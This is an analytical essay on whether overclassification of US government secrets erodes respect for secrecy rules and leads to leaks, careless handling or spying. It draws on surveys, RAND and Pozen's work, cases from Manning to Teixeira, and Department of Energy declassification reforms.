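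Heavier punishment may also make violations seem common. Nadler describes the legal scholar Dan Kahan's argument that a well-publicized crackdown on tax cheats may persuade people that everyone cheats. An agency that constantly warned its staff about leaks and careless handling could similarly persuade them that everyone breaks secrecy rules.

Carelessness can also result from the effort that rules require, without any fear or disrespect. A compliance budget is the limited amount of effort that a person will put into following rules before she starts to cut corners. A hypothetical employee is willing to spend 30 minutes a day on security, and needs three minutes to sign out each classified paper and lock it up again. She can handle ten papers a day properly. If her agency gives her 15, she will cut corners on five of them, even if she considers every marking justified.

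Whether this endangers important secrets depends on which five she neglects. If she neglects the ones she thinks are trivial, the important papers are safe as long as she judges correctly. If she neglects whichever papers reach her last, some of them will be important. Overclassification would then weaken the protection of real secrets even though she respected the rules as much as before.

Disrespect for the rules and a limited budget of effort would produce much the same carelessness but would need different remedies. A justified rule that takes an hour a day uses up a lot of the budget, however much people respect it, while a needless marking that takes no effort to obey uses up none, though it might still make people respect the agency less. To help tell the two causes apart, an agency could make procedures quicker in one office without changing the number of secrets. If staff there became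 more careful, effort was at least part of the problem. If they did not, the agency would have more reason to suspect disrespect or poor enforcement.

### People who hold secrets

None of these experiments used people with security clearances, who would probably show less spillover. They have passed an investigation and signed secrecy agreements, so they are likely to feel a stronger sense of obligation than first-year students, and they have more to lose. The Coolidge Committee conceded that unreasonable rules do less damage to obedience in the military than in civilian life.

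Cleared employees also have reasons besides the marking to protect an important secret. Someone who knows that disclosing a name could get an agent killed does not need to respect the classification system to keep quiet, just as people who resent sentencing laws do not become more willing to commit murder. The CIA employees who had stopped relying on a plain Secret stamp, even when it was justified, still added extra controls to whatever they thought mattered.

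Other differences point toward more spillover. Nadler's students spent no more than 20 minutes reading about unjust laws, while an employee may see needless markings every day for 20 years. Repetition could wear down her respect for the rules in a way that a short experiment would not detect, although she could also get used to the markings and stop minding them. The students' annoyance also had to carry over from landlords' searches to software copying, whereas the employee sees the same stamp on documents that need protection and documents that don't.

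The evidence supports a weaker premise than the one the official reviews relied on. People disobey rules they consider pointless. Severe injustice can also make them somewhat less willing to obey unrelated minor rules, at least in the short term and by their own account. There is no good evidence that ordinary, tedious overclassification makes cleared employees disregard secrets they recognize as important.

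The weaker premise still leaves some justified secrets at risk, because employees do not always recognize them. An employee who has learned to ignore markings that look silly relies on her own judgment about what is harmless. She would probably guard an agent's name as carefully as ever, but she might well leave a dull meeting agenda on her desk without noticing that a single word in it reveals a secret relationship.

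## Whether overclassification leads to leaks and careless handling

The fourth step in the argument against overclassification is that people who disrespect the markings leak more and handle secrets more carelessly. Leaks and careless handling need separate tests, because contempt for the markings might explain one and not the other. An employee who leaves a classified agenda on her desk is being careless, but a diplomat who reads a classified cable to a reporter does so deliberately, to influence the story.

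### Four kinds of breach

Officials leak in policy disputes to win an argument inside the government or build support outside it. A disclosure of conscience is a leak by someone who thinks the government is doing wrong and the public ought to know. People who handle secrets carelessly leave safes unlocked, take papers home or talk loosely, without meaning to inform an outsider. Spying is secretly giving information to a foreign government.

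Disrespect for markings should have its largest effect on careless handling. Locking up a paper takes effort and brings no reward, so a person who thinks the marking is meaningless has little reason to do it unless an inspector might check. If the argument is right, offices with many needless markings should have more unlocked safes than offices with the same workload and inspections that mark sparingly.

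When officials leak to win a policy dispute, their motive comes from the dispute, and disrespect for classification can only make them less reluctant. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013) quotes Morton Halperin, a former national security official, who wrote that vast overclassification makes it hard to persuade officials that they do harm by giving classified information to the press. If he is right, then of two officials equally eager to win an argument, the one who has seen more needlessly classified documents should be readier to leak. The timing of leaks should still follow the disputes.

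People who disclose secrets for reasons of conscience are likely to be objecting to what the secrecy hides, and the rules allow officials to hide a good deal that is objectionable. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*, officials commonly classify documents that describe unlawful conduct. Declassifying records that are needlessly secret, such as travel schedules, would not prevent these disclosures.

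The argument that overclassification leads to leaks barely applies to spying, because a spy has to deliver information that a foreign government values, and so needs real secrets. Needless classification may even hinder him by making it harder to tell which papers are worth stealing. It could help him only indirectly, by making his colleagues careless enough to leave real secrets within reach.

### The officials who leak most

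Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, interviewed journalists and officials and obtained government records on how agencies deal with leaks. He found wide agreement that leaders leak far more than their subordinates. Senior officials meet reporters regularly and know things that make the front page, while most civil servants would gain little from leaking and could lose their careers. Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., an American ambassador to Vietnam, openly called leaking his "prerogative" and one of his weapons for doing the job.

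The analysts and engineers who handle marked documents all day are apparently not among the worst leakers, as they should be if years of needless markings cause leaks by eroding respect for secrecy rules. They also have fewer chances to leak, since few of them know any reporters, so disrespect could still contribute. But the pattern suggests that opportunity and motive matter more.

The best evidence on why officials leak is a survey from the 1980s by Martin Linsky, a lecturer at Harvard. He and his colleagues surveyed hundreds of current and former executive branch officials at the level of assistant secretary and above, along with a few members of Congress, and about half responded. Of those who responded, 42 percent said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. Linsky's team thought the true share was probably higher. According to TIME, 78 percent cited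 the need to counter false or misleading information as a reason. Pozen lists the other common reasons as gaining attention for an issue and consolidating support outside the government.

None of these reasons concerns whether the information deserved to be secret. An official who wants to correct a false story might leak a document he thinks is needlessly classified, or one he thinks is rightly classified if he decides that correcting the story is worth the damage.

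Linsky's survey also did not ask specifically about classified information, as Pozen points out, so an official who had told a reporter about an unclassified quarrel over farm subsidies would count as a leaker. RAND's *Fixing Leaks* (2013), by James Bruce and George Jameson, nevertheless cites the 42 percent as the share of former officials who had disclosed classified information.

TIME also reports Linsky's conclusion that the frequency of leaks had not changed much since the early 1960s. A steady rate over twenty years would count against the idea that leaks rise and fall with needless secrecy, unless needless secrecy had also held steady. But the respondents described their own conduct, in some cases many years later, so the survey could have missed a moderate change.

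Stephen Hess wrote in 1984 that people leak to flatter their own egos, win a reporter's goodwill, help or hurt a policy, settle a grudge, test public reaction or expose an abuse. He guessed that ego was the most common motive, while former officials and academics tend to stress policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks, National Security, and Freedom of the Press* (2012), Gary Ross also found diverse motives in a later book published by an arm of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and thought some of them defensible.

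Hess's list of motives does not include contempt for secrecy markings, but a list of motives could not be expected to. If an official leaks out of vanity but would have held back had he taken the marking seriously, his leak would be listed only under vanity. To find out whether disrespect contributed, a researcher would have to ask leakers what they thought of the marking, and Linsky's survey did not include that question.

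### Leaks that the government tolerates

Every modern president has complained about leaks, but the government almost never punishes them. Pozen counted roughly a dozen people prosecuted for leaking to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, most of them under President Obama. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. Even among leaks that officials documented or referred to the Justice Department, fewer than 0.3 percent led to an indictment.

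The usual explanation for why leakers are rarely punished is that they are hard to catch and that a trial would reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks the executive branch also tolerates leaks because it benefits from them. Presidents and their advisers often want to release information without standing behind it, and such a "plant" works only if readers cannot be sure where it came from. If investigators punished every unauthorized leak, everyone would recognize the remaining anonymous stories as official. Pozen uses the term "pleaks" for the many disclosures that fall between the two, when an official has not cleared a remark with anyone but has good reason to think his superiors won't mind.

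Officials also use leaks to reach one another. A cabinet officer who cannot get past the president's staff can get a memo to the president by leaking it to a newspaper. Alexander Haig, President Reagan's first secretary of state, complained that the administration had turned the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* into "White House bulletin boards." The law against leaking makes these messages more credible, even though prosecutors rarely use it, because a person who takes some risk to reveal something presumably thinks it matters.

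In Pozen's account, overclassification does lead to leaks, but mostly without making officials lose respect for secrecy rules. When so much is classified that officials in different agencies cannot easily talk to each other, or cannot tell the public why a policy makes sense, they can leak to get around the restrictions. An official can do this and still think highly of the classification system. Pozen also allows that people might respect secrecy rules more if the government had fewer secrets, though his theory does not depend on it.

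He adds that leaks also help overclassification persist. If journalists, legislators and campaigners for openness learned nothing about the government's secrets, they might force it to repair the classification system. They learn enough from leaks that they press less hard for reform. Officials can then go on classifying too much, and the most powerful of them avoid a reform that they would dislike more than the occasional embarrassing story. A country with more overclassification could therefore have more leaks even if overclassification had not made anyone respect secrecy rules less.

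Sagar (2013), a political scientist at Princeton, disputed the idea that the executive branch chooses to be leaky. He argued that it had been unwilling and unable to stop leaks because of legal and technological constraints that are easy to underestimate, and because strong passions in American society put political pressure on elected leaders.

Pozen's best answer is that the government also neglects punishments that need no trial, such as withdrawing a clearance or firing an employee. Congress's auditors reviewed 68 Defense Department leak investigations from 1975 to 1982 and found no sign that anyone had lost a position of trust. That could mean that investigators had not identified the leakers. But Attorney General John Ashcroft acknowledged in 2002 that in most of the few cases where investigators had identified the leaker, the penalties were still "relatively inconsequential." In the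 late 1990s, for instance, an internal Justice Department office found that an assistant FBI director and a federal prosecutor had committed intentional misconduct by leaking classified information, but more senior officials overruled the finding.

These facts show that enforcement could have been stronger, but they are less useful for explaining why it wasn't. Pozen concedes that nobody can estimate precisely how often leaks have served the interests he describes. His theory and Sagar's both explain lax enforcement without mentioning what leakers think of secrecy markings.

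### The case for blaming weak enforcement

Bruce and Jameson saw the same lax enforcement as a failure. In 2012 the Pentagon set up a team to prevent leaks and asked RAND, a research organization, to assess it. The two researchers sat in on the team's weekly meetings for about four months and consulted other officials. They concluded that so few leakers are caught and punished that the incentives to leak almost always outweigh the penalties.

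Their remedy requires someone to report each leak, a senior official to take charge of the case, investigators to find the leaker, and the agency to impose a penalty. They thought the Pentagon's team concentrated too much on reporting, because little would happen after a report unless an official took charge of the case.

Overclassification has a small place in the RAND account, which lists several conditions that feed a culture of leaking. One is that officials in different parts of the government understand and apply classification standards inconsistently. The account also mentions that protecting classified information is inconvenient and makes work less efficient. One two-star chief of staff had formally asked to excuse his entire command from reviewing manuscripts for classified information, because the reviews took up resources and distracted from the mission. He may have fully respected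 secrets but not wanted to spend his officers' time on the reviews.

The researchers relied mostly on experience and expert agreement, and they acknowledged that nobody had studied the culture of leaking directly. They were also writing for the Defense Department, which would rather blame leaks on a lack of punishment than on pointless markings. But their explanation, that weak enforcement causes leaks, differs from the one about disrespect in predicting that leaks should fall under stricter enforcement even if officials keep classifying just as much.

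President Obama's prosecutions of leakers offer a rough test of whether overclassification leads to leaks. In 2013 the journalist Leonard Downie gathered complaints that the prosecutions were scaring off sources. One, quoted by NPR (2013), was that most sources worked in a "gray zone" between classified and unclassified information and were now afraid to enter it. The president's press secretary, Jay Carney, replied that the facts contradicted the idea that people had stopped leaking. Reporters have an interest in exaggerating the effect and the White House had an interest in denying it, so neither side is a reliable source. If the reporters were right, a handful of prosecutions changed behavior within a few years, without any comparable improvement in classification. But even if fear of prosecution reduced leaks, disrespect for secrecy rules could still have encouraged them.

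Edward Snowden gave journalists a huge collection of secret files during this crackdown. Fear of punishment probably restrains an official who wants a favorable story more than it restrains someone who believes he is morally obliged to act.

Weak enforcement can also damage respect for the rules. The RAND researchers noted that senior officials reportedly approve a press leak now and then without telling their staff, and that this makes leaking look legitimate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Some Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Info Are Routine*, classified information also often comes out in contacts between agencies and reporters, and not necessarily furtively. A junior employee who notices this has a reason to respect the rules less even if every marking she sees is correct. Surveys that found low respect for secrecy would therefore not by themselves show that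 overclassification had caused it.

### Why Americans spy

Spies' motives are better documented than leakers' because the government prosecutes spies. Since 1987, a Defense Department research center has kept a database of Americans involved in espionage, built largely from public sources. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) analyzed the database when it covered 173 people. The Washington Times (2008) reports the study's main counts.

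| Sole or primary motive | Before 1990 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 77 | 10 |
| Ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause | 22 | 17 |

Common motives among the other spies, including 10 of the 37 known since 1990, were ego or thrill seeking, a wish to please someone, and coercion. The shift from money to allegiance as a motive mostly reflected divided loyalty, often among naturalized citizens with roots abroad. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* reports that divided loyalty was the sole or main motive in fewer than one in five cases up to 1990 and in about half of later cases.

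Nothing in the history of overclassification would explain that change. The database includes only people whom the government identified, and the later group is small, so the exact proportions could be misleading. As with leakers, the categories also cover only the spies' motives, so they don't show what had stopped restraining them. Still, someone who risks decades in prison for money or for another country has overcome much stronger inhibitions than respect for classification markings.

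The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* found that few people joined the government intending to spy, and that the main danger came from trusted employees who decided to do so later in their careers. Disrespect for secrecy rules could explain this, since these employees would have had years to grow cynical about secrecy, but they would also have had time to run up debts, miss promotions and come to hate their superiors.

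A spy's choices can have little to do with contempt for secrets, as the case of the CIA officer Aldrich Ames shows. Ames offered information to the Soviet Union for $50,000. According to *Why Spy?* (2017), an essay in the CIA's journal, he then gave the names of Soviet officials he knew to be working in the United States and whatever else he knew about CIA operations in Moscow, and the KGB later gave him $2 million. He was able to sell secrets because he understood very well which ones mattered.

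### Manning and Snowden

Needless secrecy seems most likely to have played a part in the large disclosures of the past two decades. Pozen distinguishes such "general" leaks, which release masses of documents, from the specific leaks that senior officials favor. An official with a reputation can tell a reporter something in confidence and be believed, while a junior employee needs documents to be credible. Pozen knew of no senior policymaker who had ever been accused of unlawfully revealing thousands of pages.

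In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables, along with military reports. Some of the cables named people who had talked to American diplomats in confidence and deserved protection, but more than half were not classified. Manning said she wanted to start a public debate about American wars and diplomacy. In a statement to her court-martial, she said she had looked up the captions on the cables, learned that they were cleared for wide distribution on a government network, and concluded that this kind of information should be public.

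Manning's case comes closer to the argument about overclassification than any other major case. Manning judged that most of the material was harmless, then released all of it, including the part that was not. But she based that judgment on the markings, which she believed. The captions on the cables correctly indicated that officials did not consider them especially sensitive, and those captions also made the cables available to thousands of people.

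Daniel Ellsberg was more selective. He gave the *New York Times* the 7,000-page Pentagon Papers but held back four volumes on diplomacy because he feared that releasing them would do significant harm. In his case, disrespect for the Top Secret marking did not lead him to disclose secrets he considered justified.

Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, objected to surveillance and to the secrecy that hid it. He said he wanted the public to decide whether the government should be able to watch it so closely. His best-known disclosure was the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized the program, so there was a strong case that the public should have known that it existed. The case for publishing the methods the agency used against foreign governments was much weaker. Secrecy about surveillance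 can be excessive even when every marking complies with the executive order.

The government drew a similar lesson. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Clapper* describes testimony in which James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the main thing he had learned was to lean toward transparency, because Americans might be more likely to accept the programs if they knew more about them. His remark concerned public acceptance, which is a separate matter from whether more openness would have stopped Snowden from leaking.

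Leakers' stated motives call for some caution, because a person facing prison has every reason to claim that he was defending the public and that the material was harmless. The essay *Leaks of Classified Information* argues that leakers rarely act from a belief that the public needs to know about wrongdoing, although they often claim to. The RAND researchers, who looked at vetting, thought both Manning and Snowden had shown behavior that, in retrospect, should have raised questions about whether to trust them with secrets.

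### Teixeira, the presidents' papers and the Signal chat

Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared hundreds of pages of classified material in a chat group on Discord, a platform popular with gamers, until the documents spread across the internet in 2023. Many concerned the war in Ukraine, including the state of its defenses, which a government almost certainly has reason to keep secret. Teixeira had no public cause, and by most accounts he wanted to inform and impress his online friends. Secrets impress people only if they seem valuable, so he was relying on the prestige of the classification markings.

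The Teixeira case fits the rival explanations much better. He maintained computer systems and did not need to know what was in the intelligence he read. His superiors had caught him taking notes on it and warned him to stop, but he kept his access.

Between 2022 and 2023, documents with classification markings turned up in the homes of Donald Trump and Mike Pence and in the home and a former office of Joe Biden. Most of the papers remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether they deserved their markings. Trump said he had declassified what he took, while Biden and Pence said they had not known the papers were there. None of the three cited overclassification in his defense. Prosecutors charged Trump with deliberately keeping national defense information and obstructing its return, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024. Neither Biden nor Pence faced charges.

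Much of the carelessness can be explained without overclassification. Staff pack up an outgoing president's or vice president's office in a hurry, nobody checks every box, and until 2022 hardly anybody looked in the boxes afterwards. Overclassification may also contribute, if officials handle so many marked documents that they stop noticing the markings. Biden would fit that explanation, after 36 years in the Senate and eight as vice president, but Trump would not, since he had never held public office before 2017. Three people are too few to support a pattern either way.

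In March 2025 senior members of the Trump administration discussed an imminent attack on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group by mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted when American aircraft would take off and strike. Administration officials insisted that nothing in the chat was classified. Few kinds of information need secrecy more than the timing of an upcoming air raid, whatever its formal status, although that need would have passed within hours.

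Nobody in the Signal group complained of needless secrecy. Signal's obvious attraction was convenience, since it works on an ordinary phone, while secure systems tie people to particular rooms and devices. The chat is consistent with two explanations for why the participants didn't put up with that inconvenience. Years of encountering trivial secrets may have made them less willing to do so, or people at the top of the government may just be busy and not expect anyone to discipline them.

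Manning is the only discloser in these cases whose reasoning clearly included a belief that much of the material did not need protection. But the cases are a poor test of whether overclassification leads to carelessness, which is the most plausible part of the argument. They became famous because the disclosures were huge or the people were important. An analyst who stops locking her safe after handling many trivial classified memoranda never makes the news, and if nothing goes missing, her agency may have no record of the lapse.

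### The arithmetic of many holders

Secrets can also leak simply because many people know them. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing it at some point. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

| People who hold the secret | Chance that each discloses it | Chance that the secret survives |
|---|---|---|
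| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 37 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.05 percent | 61 percent |
| 500 | 0.1 percent | 61 percent |
| 100 | 0.1 percent | 90 percent |

A small change in attitude could therefore matter a great deal. If needless markings doubled the chance that a typical holder would disclose a secret, from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, a survey of employees would probably not detect the difference, but a secret that would probably have been kept would instead probably come out. The weak effects that psychologists have found in experiments on unjust laws could therefore be important here, if they exist among people with clearances.

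Halving the number of people who hold a secret reduces the risk of a leak as much as halving the chance that each of them discloses it, and an agency can count holders more easily than it can tell whether it has changed their attitudes. A leak is also poor evidence of widespread disrespect for secrecy rules. In the first row of the table, 999 of every 1,000 people can be expected to keep the secret, yet it still gets out more often than not.

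The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to disclose the secret, which is certainly false. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people have a 5 percent chance each and the other 990 have a 0.05 percent chance each. The average is still about 0.1 percent, and the secret still survives about 36 percent of the time. It would survive 47 percent of the time if better markings halved the risk among only the 990, and 61 percent of the time if the agency removed the ten. Where a few people account for much of the danger, vetting them or limiting what they can see reduces the risk more than improving everyone else's opinion of the rules. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but an unpopular war might tempt many of them at once.

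Overclassification may lead to leaks by giving more people access to secrets, without changing anyone's attitude toward the rules. If a base classifies its catering arrangements, the caterers need clearances, which may let them reach other secrets too, particularly on a shared network where nobody enforces need-to-know. Cutting needless classification would then reduce leaks because fewer people would need clearances, but an observer could easily conclude that people had regained respect for the rules.

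Technology has increased how much one person can disclose. Ellsberg's 7,000 pages were an extraordinary number in 1971, but Manning later copied 250,000 cables. In *Is the Classified Information Paradigm Beyond Repair?* (2014), Bruce wrote that leakers were overtaking spies as an insider threat. He also wrote that the recent internet disclosures had probably matched or exceeded all the losses through American spies and leakers since the Second World War, though he offered no calculation. Overclassification is a poor explanation for the jump in scale, because official reviewers were complaining of it in 1956 and 1970, long before anyone could carry off a quarter of a million documents.

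### What would separate cause from coincidence

A country could have both overclassification and leaks because one causes the other, or because a third thing causes both. For example, a government fighting a controversial war will classify more and also give its officials more to disagree about, and so more reason to leak. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know, for each office, how much material was needlessly classified, how many breaches occurred, how many people had access, how heavy their workload was and how likely they were to be punished. The researcher would also need to show that the overclassification came first, since agencies may respond to leaks by classifying more.

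Breaches are hard to count. The Justice Department received roughly 50 reports of possible criminal leaks a year in the late 1990s and an average of 37 a year from 2005 to 2009, and it investigated around 15 percent of them. Attorney General Janet Reno said in 2000 that the CIA and the National Security Agency had submitted the overwhelming majority. These reports are an unreliable way to compare agencies, because those two may only have been readier to report leaks, not more prone to them. Counts of careless handling have the same problem, since an office that doesn't inspect its safes won't discover that one was left open.

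A better way to study leaks would be to compare documents that reached the press with similar documents that the same officials could have leaked but did not. Experts would rate how much harm each could do, without knowing which had leaked. If officials mostly leaked papers that the experts considered harmless, disrespect for needless markings would be a plausible cause, but on that evidence not a very damaging one. To show that overclassification endangers real secrets, researchers would also have to find that officials in offices with more needless markings leak more of the papers that deserved protection.

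None of the studies of leakers and spies discussed here has data of this kind. Linsky's survey, which Pozen believed was the only one to have polled American officials about leaking, did not ask about classified information. Herbig's database contains spies but no comparison group of colleagues who stayed loyal. The RAND researchers found that the Pentagon's effort to measure leaks was still at an early stage and counted leaks without analyzing their causes. A year later Bruce wrote that the government was "not even close" to understanding the scale of the problem.

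Careless handling would be much easier to study than leaks, because it is common and inspectors can see it. An agency could choose 40 offices and have experts correct the needless markings in 20 of them, picked at random, without changing procedures or penalties. Inspectors who did not know which offices had corrected markings would then count unlocked safes and abandoned papers in all 40 for a year. They should compare only the secrets that remained classified in both groups, because the corrected offices would have fewer papers to lock up. The agency would also have to give those offices enough other work to keep their staff equally busy, since people might otherwise take better care of the remaining secrets only because they had more time.

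## Whether narrower secrecy protects better

The last step in the argument is that narrower secrecy would protect important secrets better. American agencies have narrowed their secrecy several times since the 1970s, but without experiments that could separate cause from coincidence, so the evidence has to come from records they made at the time. They usually recorded how much secrecy they had cut, which is weak evidence of whether people took better care of the remaining secrets.

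### Higher fences around fewer secrets

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, made the most thorough attempt at narrower secrecy. In December 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, revealed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, and she promised more openness. Congress wanted the department to classify less "and thereby strengthen the protection" of what stayed secret. The National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) supported this approach. It recommended "high fences around narrow areas," meaning very strict security for a few sharply defined subjects and little or no classification for less sensitive ones.

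In 1995 the Department of Energy asked Albert Narath, an executive at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, to lead the first comprehensive review of nuclear secrecy since 1946. More than 80 senior people from the Energy and Defense departments took part, and seven working groups went through some 50 headquarters classification guides. In the *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), the group said it wanted every classification decision to rest only on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk" to national security.

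Narath's group also asked which secrets classification can protect. A foreign government that wants to know the date of a weapons shipment has to steal it, because research won't reveal it. But foreign scientists can discover a fact of nature for themselves, so classifying it only delays them. Manufacturing methods fall in between, since a clever adversary may find a different way to make the same thing. This is a good reason to stop classifying facts that others can easily find out, even if needless markings never made anyone careless.

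The group recommended declassifying 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly, including how thermonuclear warheads work and how the United States prevents their unauthorized use. The group's reasoning concerned limited resources rather than respect for the rules. It thought stricter protection had become practical because the weapons complex was shrinking after the Cold War, so fewer people would need access and there would be less material to guard.

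The department carried out the declassifications much more fully than the extra protection. By the end of 2000 it had completed 45 of what it then counted as 72 recommended declassifications and approved new guidance for another 18, according to the Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001). One way to protect the 137 topics better was to make them Top Secret, but a joint report with the Department of Defense acknowledged that scientists and officials worried about the cost and the effect on their work. A second review then rejected the idea as too expensive for the benefit. It instead recommended tighter need-to-know controls for a small part of the material, and the department raised some key weapons information from Confidential to Secret.

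The department loosened security in one respect in 1998, when it stopped requiring formal accountability, a system for tracking each document, for Top Secret material. According to a redacted government *Interim Report*, the three weapons laboratories kept at least parts of their own tracking systems anyway. In March 1999 their directors asked the department to restore accountability for documents containing Secret and Top Secret weapons data.

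The department had therefore reduced what it kept secret without adding most of the stronger protections, so its experience is a poor test of the two together. Its inspections do not help much either. In 2000 inspectors visited four field offices to check how well they ran their classification programs. They read about 1,600 documents and found 32 deficiencies, most often in management support, guidance and declassification. Counts of unlocked safes or missing papers, before and after the declassifications, would have been more useful for judging whether people guarded the remaining secrets better.

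The group had also asked Congress to abandon the born-secret rule, which it thought encouraged overclassification. Under its proposal, nuclear information would have become Restricted Data only when the secretary of energy designated it. Congress left the rule as it was.

### Nuclear data released by mistake

By the late 1990s, politicians were more worried about espionage than about openness. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center complained that policymakers were rushing to "fix" alleged nuclear leaks and had almost forgotten that openness could also benefit national security. Around the same time, officials discovered nuclear data in publicly available files at the National Archives.

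The files had become public under President Clinton's 1995 order, which required agencies to declassify most records more than 25 years old. Nuclear weapons data was exempt, but reviewers did not always recognize it. Government Executive's *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (2002) describes a group of documents that the State and Defense departments had released by mistake between 1995 and 1998. They dated from the early 1950s to the mid-1970s and ranged in content from weapons design to the former locations of weapons depots.

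Congress responded in 1998 by requiring agencies to review records page by page before declassifying them, unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear data, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. In 1999, Congress extended the checks to files that agencies had already declassified. The Energy Department then reported regularly on what it found.

| Report to Congress | Pages checked | Nuclear data found |
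|---|---|---|
| First | About 948,000 | Documents totaling about 14,890 pages |
| Second, February 2000 | 52 million | About 40 pages |
| Nineteenth, November 2005 | More than 150,000 | 115 pages |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | More than 465,000 | 736 pages |

The first figure comes from the Department of Energy and counts whole documents, including pages with no nuclear data on them. The rates also differ because the department chose how much to check based on the files' subject and the agency they came from. The table therefore shows no trend, but it does show how much work caution can require. In the second report, the department checked 1.3 million pages for each page of nuclear data it found, which would take one person about two working years at ten seconds a page.

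Whether two years of work is worthwhile depends on what each page contains. The 40 pages included the weight of a nuclear device and the material of a tamper, which surrounds a bomb's core. But Aftergood noted that in 2005 the most common mistake still concerned the locations of historical depots. The rechecking that began in 1999 was nearly complete when Aftergood (2006) described a later report in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*.

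The mistakes came from a different kind of narrowing than O'Leary's, although her openness is sometimes blamed for them. Narath's group had specialists decide, topic by topic, what no longer needed protection, whereas reviewers at the State and Defense departments were working through huge quantities of old documents, selected by age, some of which contained another department's secrets. Critics of openness could fairly reply that any large declassification program will need such reviewers and that they will make mistakes.

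Training seems to have helped. In one quarter the Department of Energy checked about 1.66 million newly declassified pages and found three documents that reviewers should have withheld. It compared this with 315 such documents in about 1.36 million pages that agencies had declassified earlier. The department also reported that an earlier check of newly declassified files found no errors in 40 of 45 collections. The older files may have contained more nuclear data, so training may not explain the whole difference.

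These measurements are the best from any of the reforms. They cover one drawback of this reform, secrets that officials released by mistake, but do not show whether people at the laboratories took the remaining secrets more seriously because there were fewer of them.

### Satellite pictures, classifiers and guides

In 1995, the intelligence agencies narrowed secrecy for most satellite imagery by moving it out of restricted compartments. The pictures were still Secret, but many more people could see them. A leak therefore becomes more likely unless each person with access becomes more careful. The Moynihan Commission described the benefit as wider use, which could be worth a somewhat higher risk of leaks but is not evidence that the pictures became safer.

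The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also closed some of their most restricted programs. The Pentagon had about 150 approved programs in the mid-1990s, down from 200 in the late 1980s, and the intelligence agencies had 300 compartments, down from an estimated 800. Fewer compartments could mean that each was better protected, or only that Cold War secrets mattered less.

Agencies cut the number of original classifiers by even more, from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 by 1995. That year, the reported number of classification actions also fell to its lowest since counting began in 1979. But the Cold War had ended by then, and the count later rose again while the number of classifiers kept falling.

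One account of the mid-1990s suggests that less classification does not quickly lead to more respect for secrets. In *Government still too good at keeping secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Aftergood wrote that new classification actions had reached an all-time low and that leaks were "more common than ever." He gave no figures for the leaks, so this is only one informed observer's impression. A few years of lighter classification also may not have been enough to undo habits that employees had formed over decades.

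Later reforms concentrated on classification guides. Aftergood reports that between 2010 and 2012 agencies reviewed their guides, cut the number of guides by 25 percent and removed hundreds of specific items from classification. The 25 percent figure could be misleading, since merging two guides lowers the count without reducing the number of secrets. The number of items removed is a better measure, but the importance of those items depends on how often people had used them. ISOO had told agencies to consult outside experts where practicable, but few if any did, so the people who had written the rules were mostly reviewing their own work.

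Agencies began another review in 2016. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy System to Undergo "Thoughtful Scrutiny"* (2016) traced the idea to Narath's review and called it the system's "own attempt at self-correction." ClearanceJobs (2016) reported that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, suggested dropping the Confidential level so that agencies would concentrate on information that could do "demonstrable harm." The level survived, so whether abolishing it would have narrowed secrecy is unknown. Officials might have stamped the same papers Secret. The Moynihan Commission had found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce classification.

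### A narrow rule for science

Universities offer an example of a rule that was narrow from the start. In 1982 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, considered how to keep the Soviet Union from exploiting American research. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. It recommended restricting university research only if the technology met all four of these conditions:

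1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and the research concerns methods of production.
3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other sources are friendly countries that control it equally well.

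The fourth condition is important because restricting American scientists achieves little if a laboratory in a country without similar controls can publish the same result.

In September 1985 President Reagan issued NSDD-189, a directive on federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, the government should classify such research if national security requires controlling it. Otherwise agencies should leave it unrestricted, unless a statute requires restrictions. This spares scientists from guessing about a middle category of research that is unclassified but restricted. It also makes research harder for an agency to restrict, because the agency has to find an official with the authority to classify it and then arrange clearances and secure rooms.

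The directive is still formally in place. Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001. But a category between classified and unrestricted information kept coming back. The Congressional Research Service (2003) discussed wider controls on "sensitive but unclassified" information, and the possibility that more basic research would be classified now that the heads of some research agencies had the power to classify. Some professional groups were also starting to limit what their own members published. The directive's exception for statutes allows export controls, which can restrict unclassified technical information.

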